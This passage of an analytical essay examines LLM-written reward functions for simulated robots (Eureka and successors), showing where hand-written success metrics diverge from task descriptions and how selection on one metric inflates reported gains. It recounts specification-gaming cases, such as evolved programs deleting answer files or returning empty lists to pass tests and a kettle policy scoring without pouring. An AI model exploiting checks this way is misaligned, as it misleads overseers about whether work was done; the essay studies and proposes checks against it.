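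Writing such a metric requires knowing the simulator's variables and having a view on what it means to turn an object, but not skill at training robots. Another of Ma and colleagues' experiments suggests that people are better at this than at writing rewards. On several two-handed tasks, they replaced the first round of Eureka's search with the benchmark's human-written reward. The final reward did better than both the human-written one and the one Eureka found on its own, even where the human-written reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. If so, it makes sense for a person to write the metric F and a machine to write the reward R. But the experiment tested people's rewards, not their metrics, so the evidence is indirect.

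### Pen spinning: a definition in the targets

A person can also specify a task without writing a new metric. In the pen-spinning experiment described earlier, Ma and colleagues kept the Shadow hand's rule that a target counts as reached once the object is close enough to it. Between the two stages of training, they changed only the targets, replacing random orientations with a fixed sequence of orientations called waypoints. Reaching all the waypoints in order completes one cycle of the trick, and the sequence repeats until the episode ends.

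The language model had written the reward for turning a pen to arbitrary orientations, so the reward did not describe a spin. People defined the trick by writing a list of waypoints, and different lists produced different spinning patterns.

If the list contained only two orientations, half a turn apart, a hand could complete cycle after cycle by rocking the pen back and forth without ever spinning it. Using four orientations a quarter-turn apart prevents this, because the pen has to pass through them in order and the shortest way is to keep turning. In the reward design problem, the definition of the trick is in M, the world model, rather than in F or R, so counting the lines of code in F would understate how much a person has specified.

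### What later systems use to rank rewards

Most successors of Eureka kept its benchmarks and, with them, the metrics. This is often clearer from their method sections than from their abstracts.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents URDP, a system designed to reduce the number of training runs. URDP asks a language model for many rewards and checks how often each term recurs among them. It drops rewards whose terms duplicate those of another and spends more effort on those with unusual terms. A numerical optimiser then tunes the terms' weights by testing them in simulation. Screening the rewards needs no metric, but it measures only how consistently the language model writes a term, not whether the term works. The system's goal is still to maximise F, which Yang and colleagues define as a score computed with "the ground truth reward function".

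Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, go further. They criticise Eureka for relying on a ground-truth reward to find the best candidate, and their own system, CARD, writes one reward at a time. CARD stores earlier attempts at the task, sorted into successes and failures. When the language model revises the reward, CARD recalculates what each stored attempt would have earned. Ideally, the revised reward satisfies this condition:

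lowest average reward per step among the successes > highest average reward per step among the failures

CARD trains a policy on a revised reward function only if, in a large enough share of comparisons, the revision gives the successful attempt a higher average reward per step than the failed one. It compares averages rather than totals because successful attempts often end early. A success that earns 0.8 per step for 50 steps collects 40, while a failure that earns 0.2 per step for 500 steps collects 100.

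CARD therefore needs no ground-truth reward to compare candidates, but it does need a test of success to sort the attempts. Sun and colleagues use tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, two benchmarks that come with such tests. CARD needs only a yes or no for each attempt, which is less than Eureka needs, but this also limits where it can be used. A task such as running as fast as possible has no natural line between success and failure. Even on a task that has one, CARD can't make the comparison until some attempt has succeeded.

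*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, by Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is unusually explicit about who defines success. A user describes the task in words, such as "make humanoids stand up", and an expert writes code that returns 1 when the humanoid's torso is above a certain height. These may be two people with different ideas of the task, so a language model reconciles the description with the code before the search begins. It fills in a template with the objects involved, their starting conditions, their goal states and what may happen afterwards. The reconciled code replaces the original and is used to rank the candidate rewards, but it is never shown to the model that writes them. Reconciling the description and code improved results only slightly on its own.

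Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had no existing success metric to use in *AED*. They look for weaknesses in self-driving software by training other simulated cars to cause accidents, and an accident counts only if the self-driving car is to blame. A simulator can easily detect a collision, but deciding who is responsible normally takes an expert. The researchers train one set of adversarial cars on each candidate reward and score the results by criteria that people wrote. People also watch videos of the accidents, then choose the best and the worst reward.

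| System | Date | What ranks or filters the candidates | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | October 2023 | task metric | benchmark authors |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues | October 2024 | success or failure of stored attempts | benchmark authors |
| Reconciled task descriptions, Heng and colleagues | April 2025 | success code | an expert (here the benchmark authors), with changes by a language model |
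| AED, Qiu and colleagues | 2025 | written criteria and people's choices from videos | the researchers and human evaluators |
| URDP, Yang and colleagues | October 2025 | task metric, after a screening without one | benchmark authors |
| R2E, Chang and colleagues | October 2026 | task metric or success rate | benchmark authors |

REvolve, a 2025 system, uses human feedback instead of a metric. According to Chang and colleagues, it scores behaviour with Elo, the system chess federations use to turn the results of individual games into ratings. But when Chang and colleagues ran REvolve for comparison, they used a version with automated feedback from the environment so that every method would run without people.

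Researchers who write their own metric rather than inherit one could, even unintentionally, choose one that favours their system, and nobody could compare their results with anyone else's. But results published with inherited metrics don't show how well the search works with a metric that a user wrote quickly.

### Exact positions in a simulator, sensors on a robot

A metric such as "the cabinet's position is above 0.39" takes little compute because a physics simulator already calculates the position of every object in order to move it. The exact value can be read from memory. NVIDIA's introduction to Isaac Gym describes an interface for calculating observations and rewards from such data on the graphics processor, with tens of thousands of copies of a task running at once.

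Having so many copies also makes the score precise. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of half a percentage point over 10,000 attempts but 11 points over 20, which is too large to tell a good candidate from a slightly better one.

A real cabinet has no such number to read, so somebody has to fit a sensor to the door, track it with a camera or watch it. For a robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube, OpenAI's team used a cube with internal sensors that measured the angles of its faces. Each method adds its own errors, and a tolerance of 0.1 radians is meaningless if the camera's estimate of the angle is off by as much.

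The sensors a robot uses to act may not measure whether it succeeded. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards written by a language model for a robot hand that uses real touch sensors to rotate objects about several axes. Touch sensors mainly register contact, so counting completed rotations on a real hand may require a camera, a marked object or an observer.

Human labels are the most flexible replacement, but they are slow. Suppose a person needs one minute to watch an attempt, note the result and put the object back. Judging the 80 candidates of one Eureka run on 20 attempts each would take 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours. Eureka also reports F at regular intervals during training, and measuring it at ten points would take about 270 hours. Such a search is practical only in simulation. The engineers can then transfer the final policy to a robot and measure success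 there once, by any available method. They therefore select the reward with one metric and evaluate the robot with another, and a policy may do well on the first by exploiting something that only happens in the simulator.

### Tasks that come without a metric

Sometimes a metric is missing only because nobody has written it yet. A new task in an existing simulator, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it, may need only one line of code to define success. Heng and colleagues have a language model write this code from the task description and from the description and success code of another task in the same environment. This lets the model extend a person's definitions to new tasks. Systems such as LEARN-Opt leave more of this work to the model.

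For other tasks, a few lines of code can't define success. Ma and colleagues give "running with natural gait" as an example of a goal that may be difficult to express as a metric. The simulator records every joint angle of the humanoid, so the necessary measurements are available, but people can't state a rule that separates natural movement from unnatural movement, even though they recognise the difference. The same is true of judging whether a shirt is neatly folded.

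Open-ended tasks are difficult for a different reason. Many very different houses would satisfy a request to build an attractive house in the game Minecraft, and a test written for one of them would reject the others. Qiu and colleagues needed to judge responsibility for accidents, which also depends on traffic rules and on what the other drivers could reasonably have expected. They put some of this into written criteria but still had people watch the videos.

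## Do hand-written success metrics capture the task as described?

In the appendix to their Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues print each task's description directly above the formula for its success metric, F. The language model writes rewards from the description and the search ranks them by the formula, so the description and formula should define the same task. Ma and colleagues do not compare them. The comparison below is based on the printed text, and the code that ran may differ from the printed formulas.

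In many of the 29 pairs, the metric fits the task description. For a quadcopter that should hover near a fixed position, the score is its negative distance from that position. A pot that two hands should lift to a marked place counts as lifted when it is within 0.05 of that place. For other tasks, F covers only one measurable part of the task, so a policy can satisfy F without doing what the description asks for.

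### Pouring without water

In the kettle task, the robot should hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The simulator represents the water by many small balls. F is 1 if the spout is less than 0.05 from the bucket and 0 otherwise, and its formula includes neither the balls nor the angle of the kettle. If the unit is the metre, a robot would score 1 for holding a full kettle upright with its spout at the bucket, and 0 for pouring every ball into the bucket from 10 centimetres away.

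The rewards have the same gap. Ma and colleagues print three for this task: the benchmark's own, one that Eureka derived from it, and one from the earlier system L2R. All three are built from distances between hands, handles, spout and bucket, and none has a term for the balls or for tilting the kettle. Their respective success rates of 0.11, 0.91 and 0.07 measure how often each policy brings the spout to the bucket. The policy that scores 0.91 may well pour some water too, but it would score the same if it poured none.

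Several other two-handed tasks have similar gaps.

| Task as described | Condition for success | What would also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottle, open its cap, keep the cap from falling | distance > 0.03 (presumably between cap and bottle) | a cap lying on the floor |
| Hold and swing a two-handled cup with both hands | orientation within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of the target | a cup that one hand has turned |
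| Press a button with the fingers of both hands | heights of the two switches add up to less than 1.35 | one switch pressed twice as far, if it can move that far |
| Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | object within 0.2 of the bucket | an object beside the bucket, if the bucket is narrow enough |

A condition that is missing from F does no harm if the simulator enforces it. In the handover task, one hand has to throw an object to the other, and F tests only whether the object ends up within 0.03 of its target. The bases of the hands are fixed, and the first hand can neither reach the target nor roll the object there, so throwing is the only way to succeed.

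A different problem is that F gives half a point for pushing only the left of the two blocks to its target, but nothing for pushing only the right one. The description treats the blocks alike, so this is probably an oversight. A policy that always places only the left block scores 0.5, the same as a policy that places both blocks in half of its episodes and neither in the other half. Because Ma and colleagues report the average score as a success rate, a policy that has never completed this task can have a reported success rate of 50%.

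Sometimes the description is probably wrong, not the metric. The descriptions of two of the catching tasks, CatchOver2Underarm and TwoCatchUnderarm, differ only in the task name, and both require the hands to throw two objects at once. But F contains one distance for CatchOver2Underarm and two for TwoCatchUnderarm. The robot also observes 422 numbers in the first task and 446 in the second. The ordinary one-object version also has 422, so almost certainly CatchOver2Underarm has only one object and somebody copied the wrong description.

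### Four door tasks

The clearest contradictions are in four tasks with a double door. Each half has a handle, and the handles are close together when the door is shut and far apart when it is open. F compares the distance between the handles with 0.5.

| Task name | Description in the Eureka paper | Distance for success | State of the door at success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | open a closed door | below 0.5 | closed |
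| DoorCloseOutward | open a closed door | below 0.5 | closed |
| DoorOpenInward | close an open door | above 0.5 | open |
| DoorOpenOutward | close an open door | below 0.5 | closed |

Each of the four descriptions is the reverse of its task's name. The likely cause is a sentence in the benchmark's paper, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes the tasks in pairs. Under the heading "Door Open Inward/Door Close Outward", it uses the phrase "closed/opened door to be opened/closed". The first word in each slashed pair applies to the first task, so DoorOpenInward starts with a closed door. The Eureka paper instead applies the first words to the closing task and the second words to the opening task. The same mistake would explain the other pair of descriptions.

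For three of the tasks, F agrees with the name, so only the description is wrong. DoorOpenOutward is harder to explain, because its F agrees with the description and contradicts the name. If the door starts closed, as the name implies, the condition already holds at the start, so a robot that did nothing would succeed in every episode. This may be just a misprint. Only the released code can show which way the inequality pointed in the experiments, and until someone checks it, we can't say that the results contain an error.

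The reversed descriptions probably did reach the language model, since Ma and colleagues present them as verbatim. For DoorCloseInward, the model would have received an instruction to open a closed door, next to a task name with the opposite meaning. A reward that taught the robot to open the door would score close to 0, and under Eureka's standing instructions the model would then have to rewrite the reward completely. The search can therefore recover from a wrong description as long as F is right, but it has no similar way to recover from a wrong F.

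Later researchers copied the descriptions. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reprints three of them in reversed form. *R2E*, published three years after Eureka, still describes DoorCloseOutward as the task of opening a closed door.

An error in F would do more damage in systems that also train on it. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024) uses the same 20 two-handed tasks. Its language model writes code that estimates how far the robot has got with the task, rather than a reward. The system divides these estimates into levels, counts the robot's visits to each level, and gives the robot a bonus proportional to 1/√(number of visits), which encourages it to reach levels it has rarely visited. The system adds this bonus to the benchmark's reward for success and keeps the most successful of four policies. It therefore uses the benchmark's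 definition of success both to train the policies and to choose among them.

Their example of a good progress function for the cup task has two parts, gripping the handles and rotating the cup, but F tests only the rotation. This suggests that a language model can include parts of a task that the metric leaves out, although selection by F still ignores them.

### The humanoid that people preferred

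"To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" is one of the shortest descriptions, and F, which measures forward progress, fits its wording quite well. But any forward movement counts, including the squat jumps, duck walk and hopping from the human-feedback experiment.

Staying upright doesn't count either, except as a means of moving forward. A humanoid that runs fast and then falls loses nothing in speed per step. In the training log that Ma and colleagues print for one humanoid reward, F rose to 3.79, while the average episode length grew slowly from 32 steps to a maximum of 142, which suggests that many episodes still ended in a fall.

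Besides the three comments on the humanoid's gait, the person giving feedback asked the language model to restore the low-torso penalty it had dropped. These four comments led to a sequence of five rewards, whereas the metric-driven search went through 400 candidates to produce its best humanoid.

Some of the code in these five rewards doesn't do what its comments describe. One term is supposed to penalise the humanoid for having both feet off the ground, but the two values it reads, out of 108 in the humanoid's observation, are both joint forces according to the order in the printed observation code. The person didn't need to notice this, because their feedback was about the behaviour, not the code.

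A large majority of 20 students preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback to the faster one from the metric-driven search. The students saw the two videos in random order, and their knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. Ma and colleagues also judged the preferred gait to be safer and more stable.

With 20 votes, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so a large majority probably reflects a real preference between these two videos. But the students saw only one policy from each method, so adding voters would have made this preference more certain without showing how often human feedback leads to a better gait. Students watching a simulation may also care less about speed than someone who needs a fast robot.

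The students chose the video they preferred rather than judging which humanoid better fitted the description. If the goal is to run as fast as possible, the faster humanoid fits it better. The study is therefore weak evidence that F departed from the description. It is better evidence that both the description and F left out how the humanoid should move, which the person specified only after watching it.

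### Fitness functions that evolution exploited

Researchers in digital evolution have a longer record of such problems. Their programs copy simulated creatures or pieces of code, change the copies at random, and let those with the highest fitness scores produce most of the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results. One category covers cases in which the fitness function itself, the counterpart of F, differed from what the researcher wanted.

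Karl Sims evolved block-built creatures in 1994 and scored their locomotion by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy, which falling turns into speed. Some creatures somersaulted to travel further. The metric didn't specify where the speed had to come from. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before measuring.

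Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump. He first scored the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity, but this ignored the starting height, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air. The second metric measured a change in height but did not require the whole body to leave the ground.

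The third case is GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty code and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and every program then received a perfect score.

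These stories can't show how often metrics fail, because they were selected for being surprising, with 32 chosen from 90 submissions. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

Evolution selected these creatures and programs directly by their fitness, so any variant that exploited the metric had more offspring. In Eureka, the policy instead trains on the reward R and never receives F, so the search can exploit a flaw in F only if one of its few hundred candidate rewards happens to train a policy that does so. That makes exploitation less likely, but it offers no protection if the flawed behaviour is also the easiest to learn, as holding a kettle near a bucket is easier than pouring from it.

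### Accepting bad behaviour and rejecting good behaviour

The evolutionary cases and the upright kettle are all false acceptances, in which the metric gives a high score to behaviour that the researcher would reject. A metric can also produce false rejections, as F does when a robot pours all the water into the bucket from too far away.

The two errors affect a reward search differently. Suppose one candidate reward trains a policy that pours in 60% of episodes, with the spout at the bucket, and another trains a policy that holds the spout there in 90% of episodes but never pours. The second reward scores higher on F, so the language model refines it. More search makes this worse because it gives the system more chances to find a policy that F wrongly accepts.

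False rejections do less harm if they affect every candidate equally. If F misses half of all successes at random, true success rates of 60% and 40% are measured as 30% and 20%. The order is still right, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from noise in single training runs. False rejections do more harm if F always rejects one particular solution, such as pouring from a height. The search then discards every reward that leads to this solution, and the user sees only a low score, which a policy that has learned nothing would also get.

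False rejections turned out to be common in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of language models. It gives a model a real software problem and counts the problem as solved if the model's code change passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the failures blamed on the models were therefore caused by the tests. The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited problems with many failures. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit doesn't show how many of the others are flawed.

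### Checks before a search

A user can score a few hand-made attempts before training anything. In a simulator, this often requires no robot skill, because a script can put the objects wherever it likes. Five attempts would cover most of the cases above:

- The robot does nothing.
- It completes the task in the expected way.
- It completes the task in a different but acceptable way.
- It narrowly fails.
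- It meets the condition by the cheapest trick the user can think of.

The first attempt would reveal that a door counts as opened before the hands move. The third and fifth would reveal both errors in the kettle metric. A single still tower would have exposed the flaw in Krcah's first metric, and an empty list would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test. These judgements are made in hindsight, so they do not measure how many flaws the method catches in practice. CARD, by Sun and colleagues, screens rewards by comparing attempts in a similar way, but it assumes the definition of success is correct. The main weakness of testing metrics this way is that people can test only the tricks they think of, and most of the exploits that Lehman and colleagues collected surprised the experts who had written the metrics.

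Measures of side effects can catch some of the rest. For a robot, these might be falls, dropped objects, contact forces and energy use. Eureka already logs the length of each episode, which reveals the humanoid's probable falls, although the search doesn't select on it. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, evolution designed a lens system that scored twice as well as solutions an earlier paper had considered optimal. One of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a limit on thickness, but printing it next to the score would have revealed the problem.

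Adding such a measure to the metric can create a new loophole. Researchers using GenProg limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Reporting side effects separately may therefore be safer, at least until someone has seen which policies score well on them.

The best-supported check is to run a small search and watch the top-scoring policies. Krcah's creatures were excellent jumpers by the numbers, and he discovered the trick only when he watched them. Researchers found the deleted answer files by inspecting programs that had perfect scores but were plainly still broken. In the humanoid experiment, every correction to the gait came from watching it. Watching also takes little time. A Eureka run has one winner per iteration, so five runs produce 25 videos from 400 candidates. Scores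 that jump suddenly or start out nearly perfect are the ones to look at first.

Whether anyone notices that a metric has failed can depend on who inspects the results. In a geophysics project, Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, with a standard criterion from the field as the fitness function. The experimenters were delighted with the high scores, but an expert who looked at the layouts said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution.

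The user also has to repeat the check after each repair, since a new metric can have a new flaw, as Krcah's second one did. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found low energies by violating a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

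## What do reported gains show when one metric both selects and scores?

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperform expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both numbers come from F, the success metric already used to select the winning rewards from hundreds of candidates. A reward can score high on F because it trains the intended behaviour, because the training run was lucky, or because the trained behaviour satisfies F without doing the task. Comparing it with a baseline that had fewer chances to score well can also exaggerate its advantage.

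### The two headline numbers

The 83% is a share of tasks, and it seems to include ties, although the abstract says "outperforms". In their results section, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka does at least as well as the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

The 52% is meant to show the size of the gain. Metrics such as speed and success rate have different units, so Ma and colleagues convert them to a human normalised score:

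(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

The seven-task comparison uses this scale. Training on F itself ("Sparse") counts as 0, and training on the human-written reward ("Human") normally counts as 1. "Method" is the F score after training on the new reward.

The cabinet task showed how a small denominator inflates this score. Here are two invented tasks with success rates as F:

| | Sparse | Human | Method | Normalised score |
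|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Task B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

The new reward beats the human-written reward by 10 percentage points on task A and 8 on task B, yet its normalised score is more than four times as high on B. Random variation in training could easily have lowered the human-written reward's score on task B from 0.12 to 0.11, which would have raised the normalised score to 10.

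Ma and colleagues noticed several such outliers and limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. In the example, this cuts task B to 3 and the average to 2.07, so gains of 8 and 10 points still count as an "improvement of 107%". The lower limit also helps the method, since a reward that does far worse than training on F counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

If the 52% is the average score minus 1, as the wording suggests, very different results could produce a similar figure. For example, eight tasks at the upper limit and 21 exact ties with the human-written rewards would give 55%. So a user can't infer from the 52% how much improvement to expect on a typical task.

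### Luck in the winning score

During the search, each candidate's score comes from one training run, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose 16 candidates each have a true score of 0.5, and luck adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 16 errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's expected score is about 0.68. Searching more candidates raises that expected score to 0.74 with 80 and 0.80 with 400, even if every candidate's true score is still 0.5.

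Some candidates are equally good. Yang and colleagues found that two of the rewards Eureka wrote in one iteration for the four-legged ant, samples 9 and 15, had the same logic but different variable names. Any difference between the scores of two such rewards comes from training, not from the rewards.

Usually the candidates also differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how large that part is. For each of four tasks, they trained policies on five rewards written by a language model, using the same five random seeds for each reward, giving 25 results per task. They estimated how much of the variation in the results came from the choice of reward.

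| Task | Variation due to the reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid) | 96% | 66–100% |
| KeyCorridor (a harder grid puzzle with a key) | 50% | 0–90% |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 19% | 0–70% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 0–63% |

In the simple model above, these percentages are also the share of a winner's lead that should remain after retraining with a new seed. A DoorKey reward that scored 20 points above the average candidate would keep about 19 of those points, while a Hopper reward with the same lead would keep one or two. With only five rewards per task, the intervals are very wide, so the contrast between DoorKey and Hopper is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

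On DoorKey, a single reward from the language model led to 58% success on average, and success varied mostly from one reward to another. Wang and colleagues then generated three rewards at a time, gave each a short trial and trained fully on the best, and success rose to 92%. If each reward either works or fails, and 58% work, at least one of three will work 93% of the time. The observed rate is close to that, so selection on this task did find better rewards.

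In Eureka, the five new training runs on the final reward correct for much of this luck. Their scores don't depend on the luck of the run that won the search, so in the example with equally good candidates they would average 0.5, not 0.68. The correction is complete only if nobody makes another choice afterwards, and Eureka reports the best of five searches per task. If that choice used the averages of the new runs, the reported score would be about 0.05 too high, because the average of five runs has an error of about 0.045.

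For the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues also give confidence intervals, calculated from 100 training runs (five for each of the 20 final rewards). These show that Eureka's lead over the human-written rewards is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs, but not how much the result would change if someone repeated the searches and got different final rewards.

Scoring each new run at the best of its ten checkpoints adds another upward bias. A policy whose score fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would get about 0.65 if the ten values were independent. Averaging five runs doesn't remove this bias, because each run's score is too high.

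The rule is the same for every method, so its effect would cancel out if all policies fluctuated equally. But Ma and colleagues note that training on Eureka's rewards is on average less smooth than training on the human-written ones. If the standard deviation were 0.1 for Eureka and 0.05 for the human-written reward, Eureka would lead by 0.65 to 0.58 with no real difference between them. The rule is defensible in that a user can save the policy at its peak and use it, but they would have to score it again to know how good it is.

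Choosing a checkpoint doesn't require F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilt 14 reward-design methods in a common framework and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. One of the four is to keep the checkpoint with the highest total under the candidate's own reward. These totals can rank checkpoints of one candidate because the scale stays the same, though they can't rank different candidates, as the toy cart showed.

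### Errors that retraining repeats

Training new policies with the same reward and scoring them with F can't reveal that the reward exploits a gap in F. If the reward trains a robot to hold a full kettle next to a bucket without pouring, five new policies will do the same, and all five will count as successes under F. Their average score precisely measures performance on F, but doesn't show whether the robot pours the water.

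We can write a candidate's score in the search as a sum:

measured F = U + E + L

A candidate's F score is the sum of U, how well the policy does what the user wants; E, the credit F gives by mistake; and L, the luck of the run. Suppose the three vary independently among 16 candidates, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average candidate scores 0.5. The winner's expected score is then about 0.81, with U, E and L each contributing about 0.10 of its lead over the average. New runs of the winner bring new luck, so its expected score falls to about 0.70. Its value to the user is about 0.60, but the F scores could look the same if F were perfect and the reward were really worth 0.70.

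Nobody knows how large E is for Eureka's 29 tasks. E is probably small for the quadcopter hovering task, whose metric matches its description well, but it could be large for the kettle task.

### Baselines with fewer chances

Eureka's final reward is the one that scored highest on F among up to 400 candidates. The benchmark designers presumably tried several versions of their rewards, but there is no sign that they used F to choose among hundreds, and they may have cared about things F doesn't measure. Part of Eureka's lead may therefore come from the amount of selection rather than the language model's skill at writing rewards. The searches that started from human-written rewards showed that those rewards could be improved, as measured by F.

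The training settings, by contrast, suit the human-written rewards, and different settings might have raised Eureka's scores further. The two advantages work in opposite directions, but the size of each is unknown, so we can't assume they cancel.

Ma and colleagues were more careful when comparing Eureka with L2R, the earlier system. L2R got five runs of 16 rewards each, so they also compared it with Eureka after the first iteration, when both had tried the same number of rewards, and found that Eureka was already ahead.

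They also tested whether generating more candidates would work as well as Eureka's feedback. Two iterations of 16 beat a single batch of 32 on both benchmarks, and they call the iterative search "indispensable". But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, when Eureka was run on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a single batch of 80 rewards without feedback did about as well as five iterations of 16 (the single batch was ahead by 0.01). Many of these tasks were easy, and language models had improved since 2023, which may explain the disagreement. Feedback did help on three of the ten tasks when there were only 16 candidates in total. Still, the result suggests that picking the best of many candidates by F can produce much of the gain usually credited to the model's revisions.

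An unequal training budget can reverse a result. Wang and colleagues let a language model revise its reward for the Hopper after short trial runs, and the final policy scored 525, against 453 for a policy trained on the simulator's standard reward. But the trial runs had used 600 extra episodes. A policy trained on the standard reward for the same total of 1,600 episodes scored 882. On DoorKey, by contrast, extra training raised the baseline only from 2% to 5%, far below the 98% reached with the revised rewards.

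The same problem affects comparisons between reward-search systems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran six published methods with the same language model and learning algorithm on each benchmark, and gave all but one the same budget of 40 training runs per search. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards, did best on three of four benchmarks. Among the others, no method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty, although several of the original papers reported clear gains over Eureka. These searches were half as large as one of Eureka's, so some methods may need more candidates to show an advantage.

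### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Eureka uses PPO with the same settings to train policies on candidate rewards and to train its final policies. A reward could win because it suits that algorithm and those settings, yet do badly with others. Booth, Knox and colleagues call this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They define a reward as overfit if it beats another reward under the conditions used to choose it but loses to that reward across a wider range of conditions.

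They tested this with a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world of Singh and colleagues, where a reward again consists of four numbers and success is the number of steps without hunger. They removed rewards that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward under several settings and ranked the rewards by success over all of training.

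The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so a reward that beat another under the first setting also beat it under the second only about 53% or 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11.

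One reward function gave 0.1 on steps when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 on all other steps. Across 1,000 new trials, agents with this reward were not hungry on about 94,000 of 400,000 steps with the lower discount factor, but on only about 13,000 with the higher one.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared PPO, Q-learning, A2C and DDQN on 107 rewards written by experts. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The difference persisted but shrank by almost half, as one would expect because they had picked this reward as an extreme case.

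These experiments probably overstate the problem for Eureka. The rankings use ten agents per reward, and noise alone pushes tau towards zero. Counting success over all of training also gives more weight to learning speed than Eureka's peak scores do, and learning speed depends heavily on the settings. The experiments were also all run in one small grid world.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design rewards for this task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a small bonus for the ten best agents. Participants could use the true success measure as a reward, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97% of them wrote a shaped reward.

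Fifty-three percent of the final rewards were wrong, meaning that the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the task in every layout of the grid. A common cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever.

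To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all the rewards each person tried, using three algorithms with standard settings. They counted a person as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one of the algorithms. This happened to 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test counts people as overfitting fairly easily, since any of several earlier rewards could win with any of three algorithms.

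For Eureka, the study suggests that outperforming an expert's reward is less impressive than it sounds, although the study's experts had only an hour, while a benchmark's designers may have had months. It also suggests that a reward's rank may not carry over to another algorithm. Testing this would require retraining policies on both Eureka's and the human-written rewards with an algorithm that neither Eureka nor the human designers had used.

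### Tests with a measure the search never used

A stronger test would score the final policies with a measure not used to choose the rewards, most simply a second success metric. For the kettle, the search could use the distance between spout and bucket, and the final test could count the balls in the bucket. The second metric has to be wrong in different cases from the first. If neither metric measures whether anything lands in the bucket, both can give a high score to a robot that never pours.

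Human ratings can serve the same purpose, as in the comparison where most of 20 students preferred the slower humanoid. So can tests in new environments. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts' rewards were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on a humanoid in a second simulator, where it beat the human-written reward by 7.68 to 5.92. But they ran a new search there, again guided by forward speed, so the result shows that the method works in another simulator, not that a reward found in one simulator works in another.

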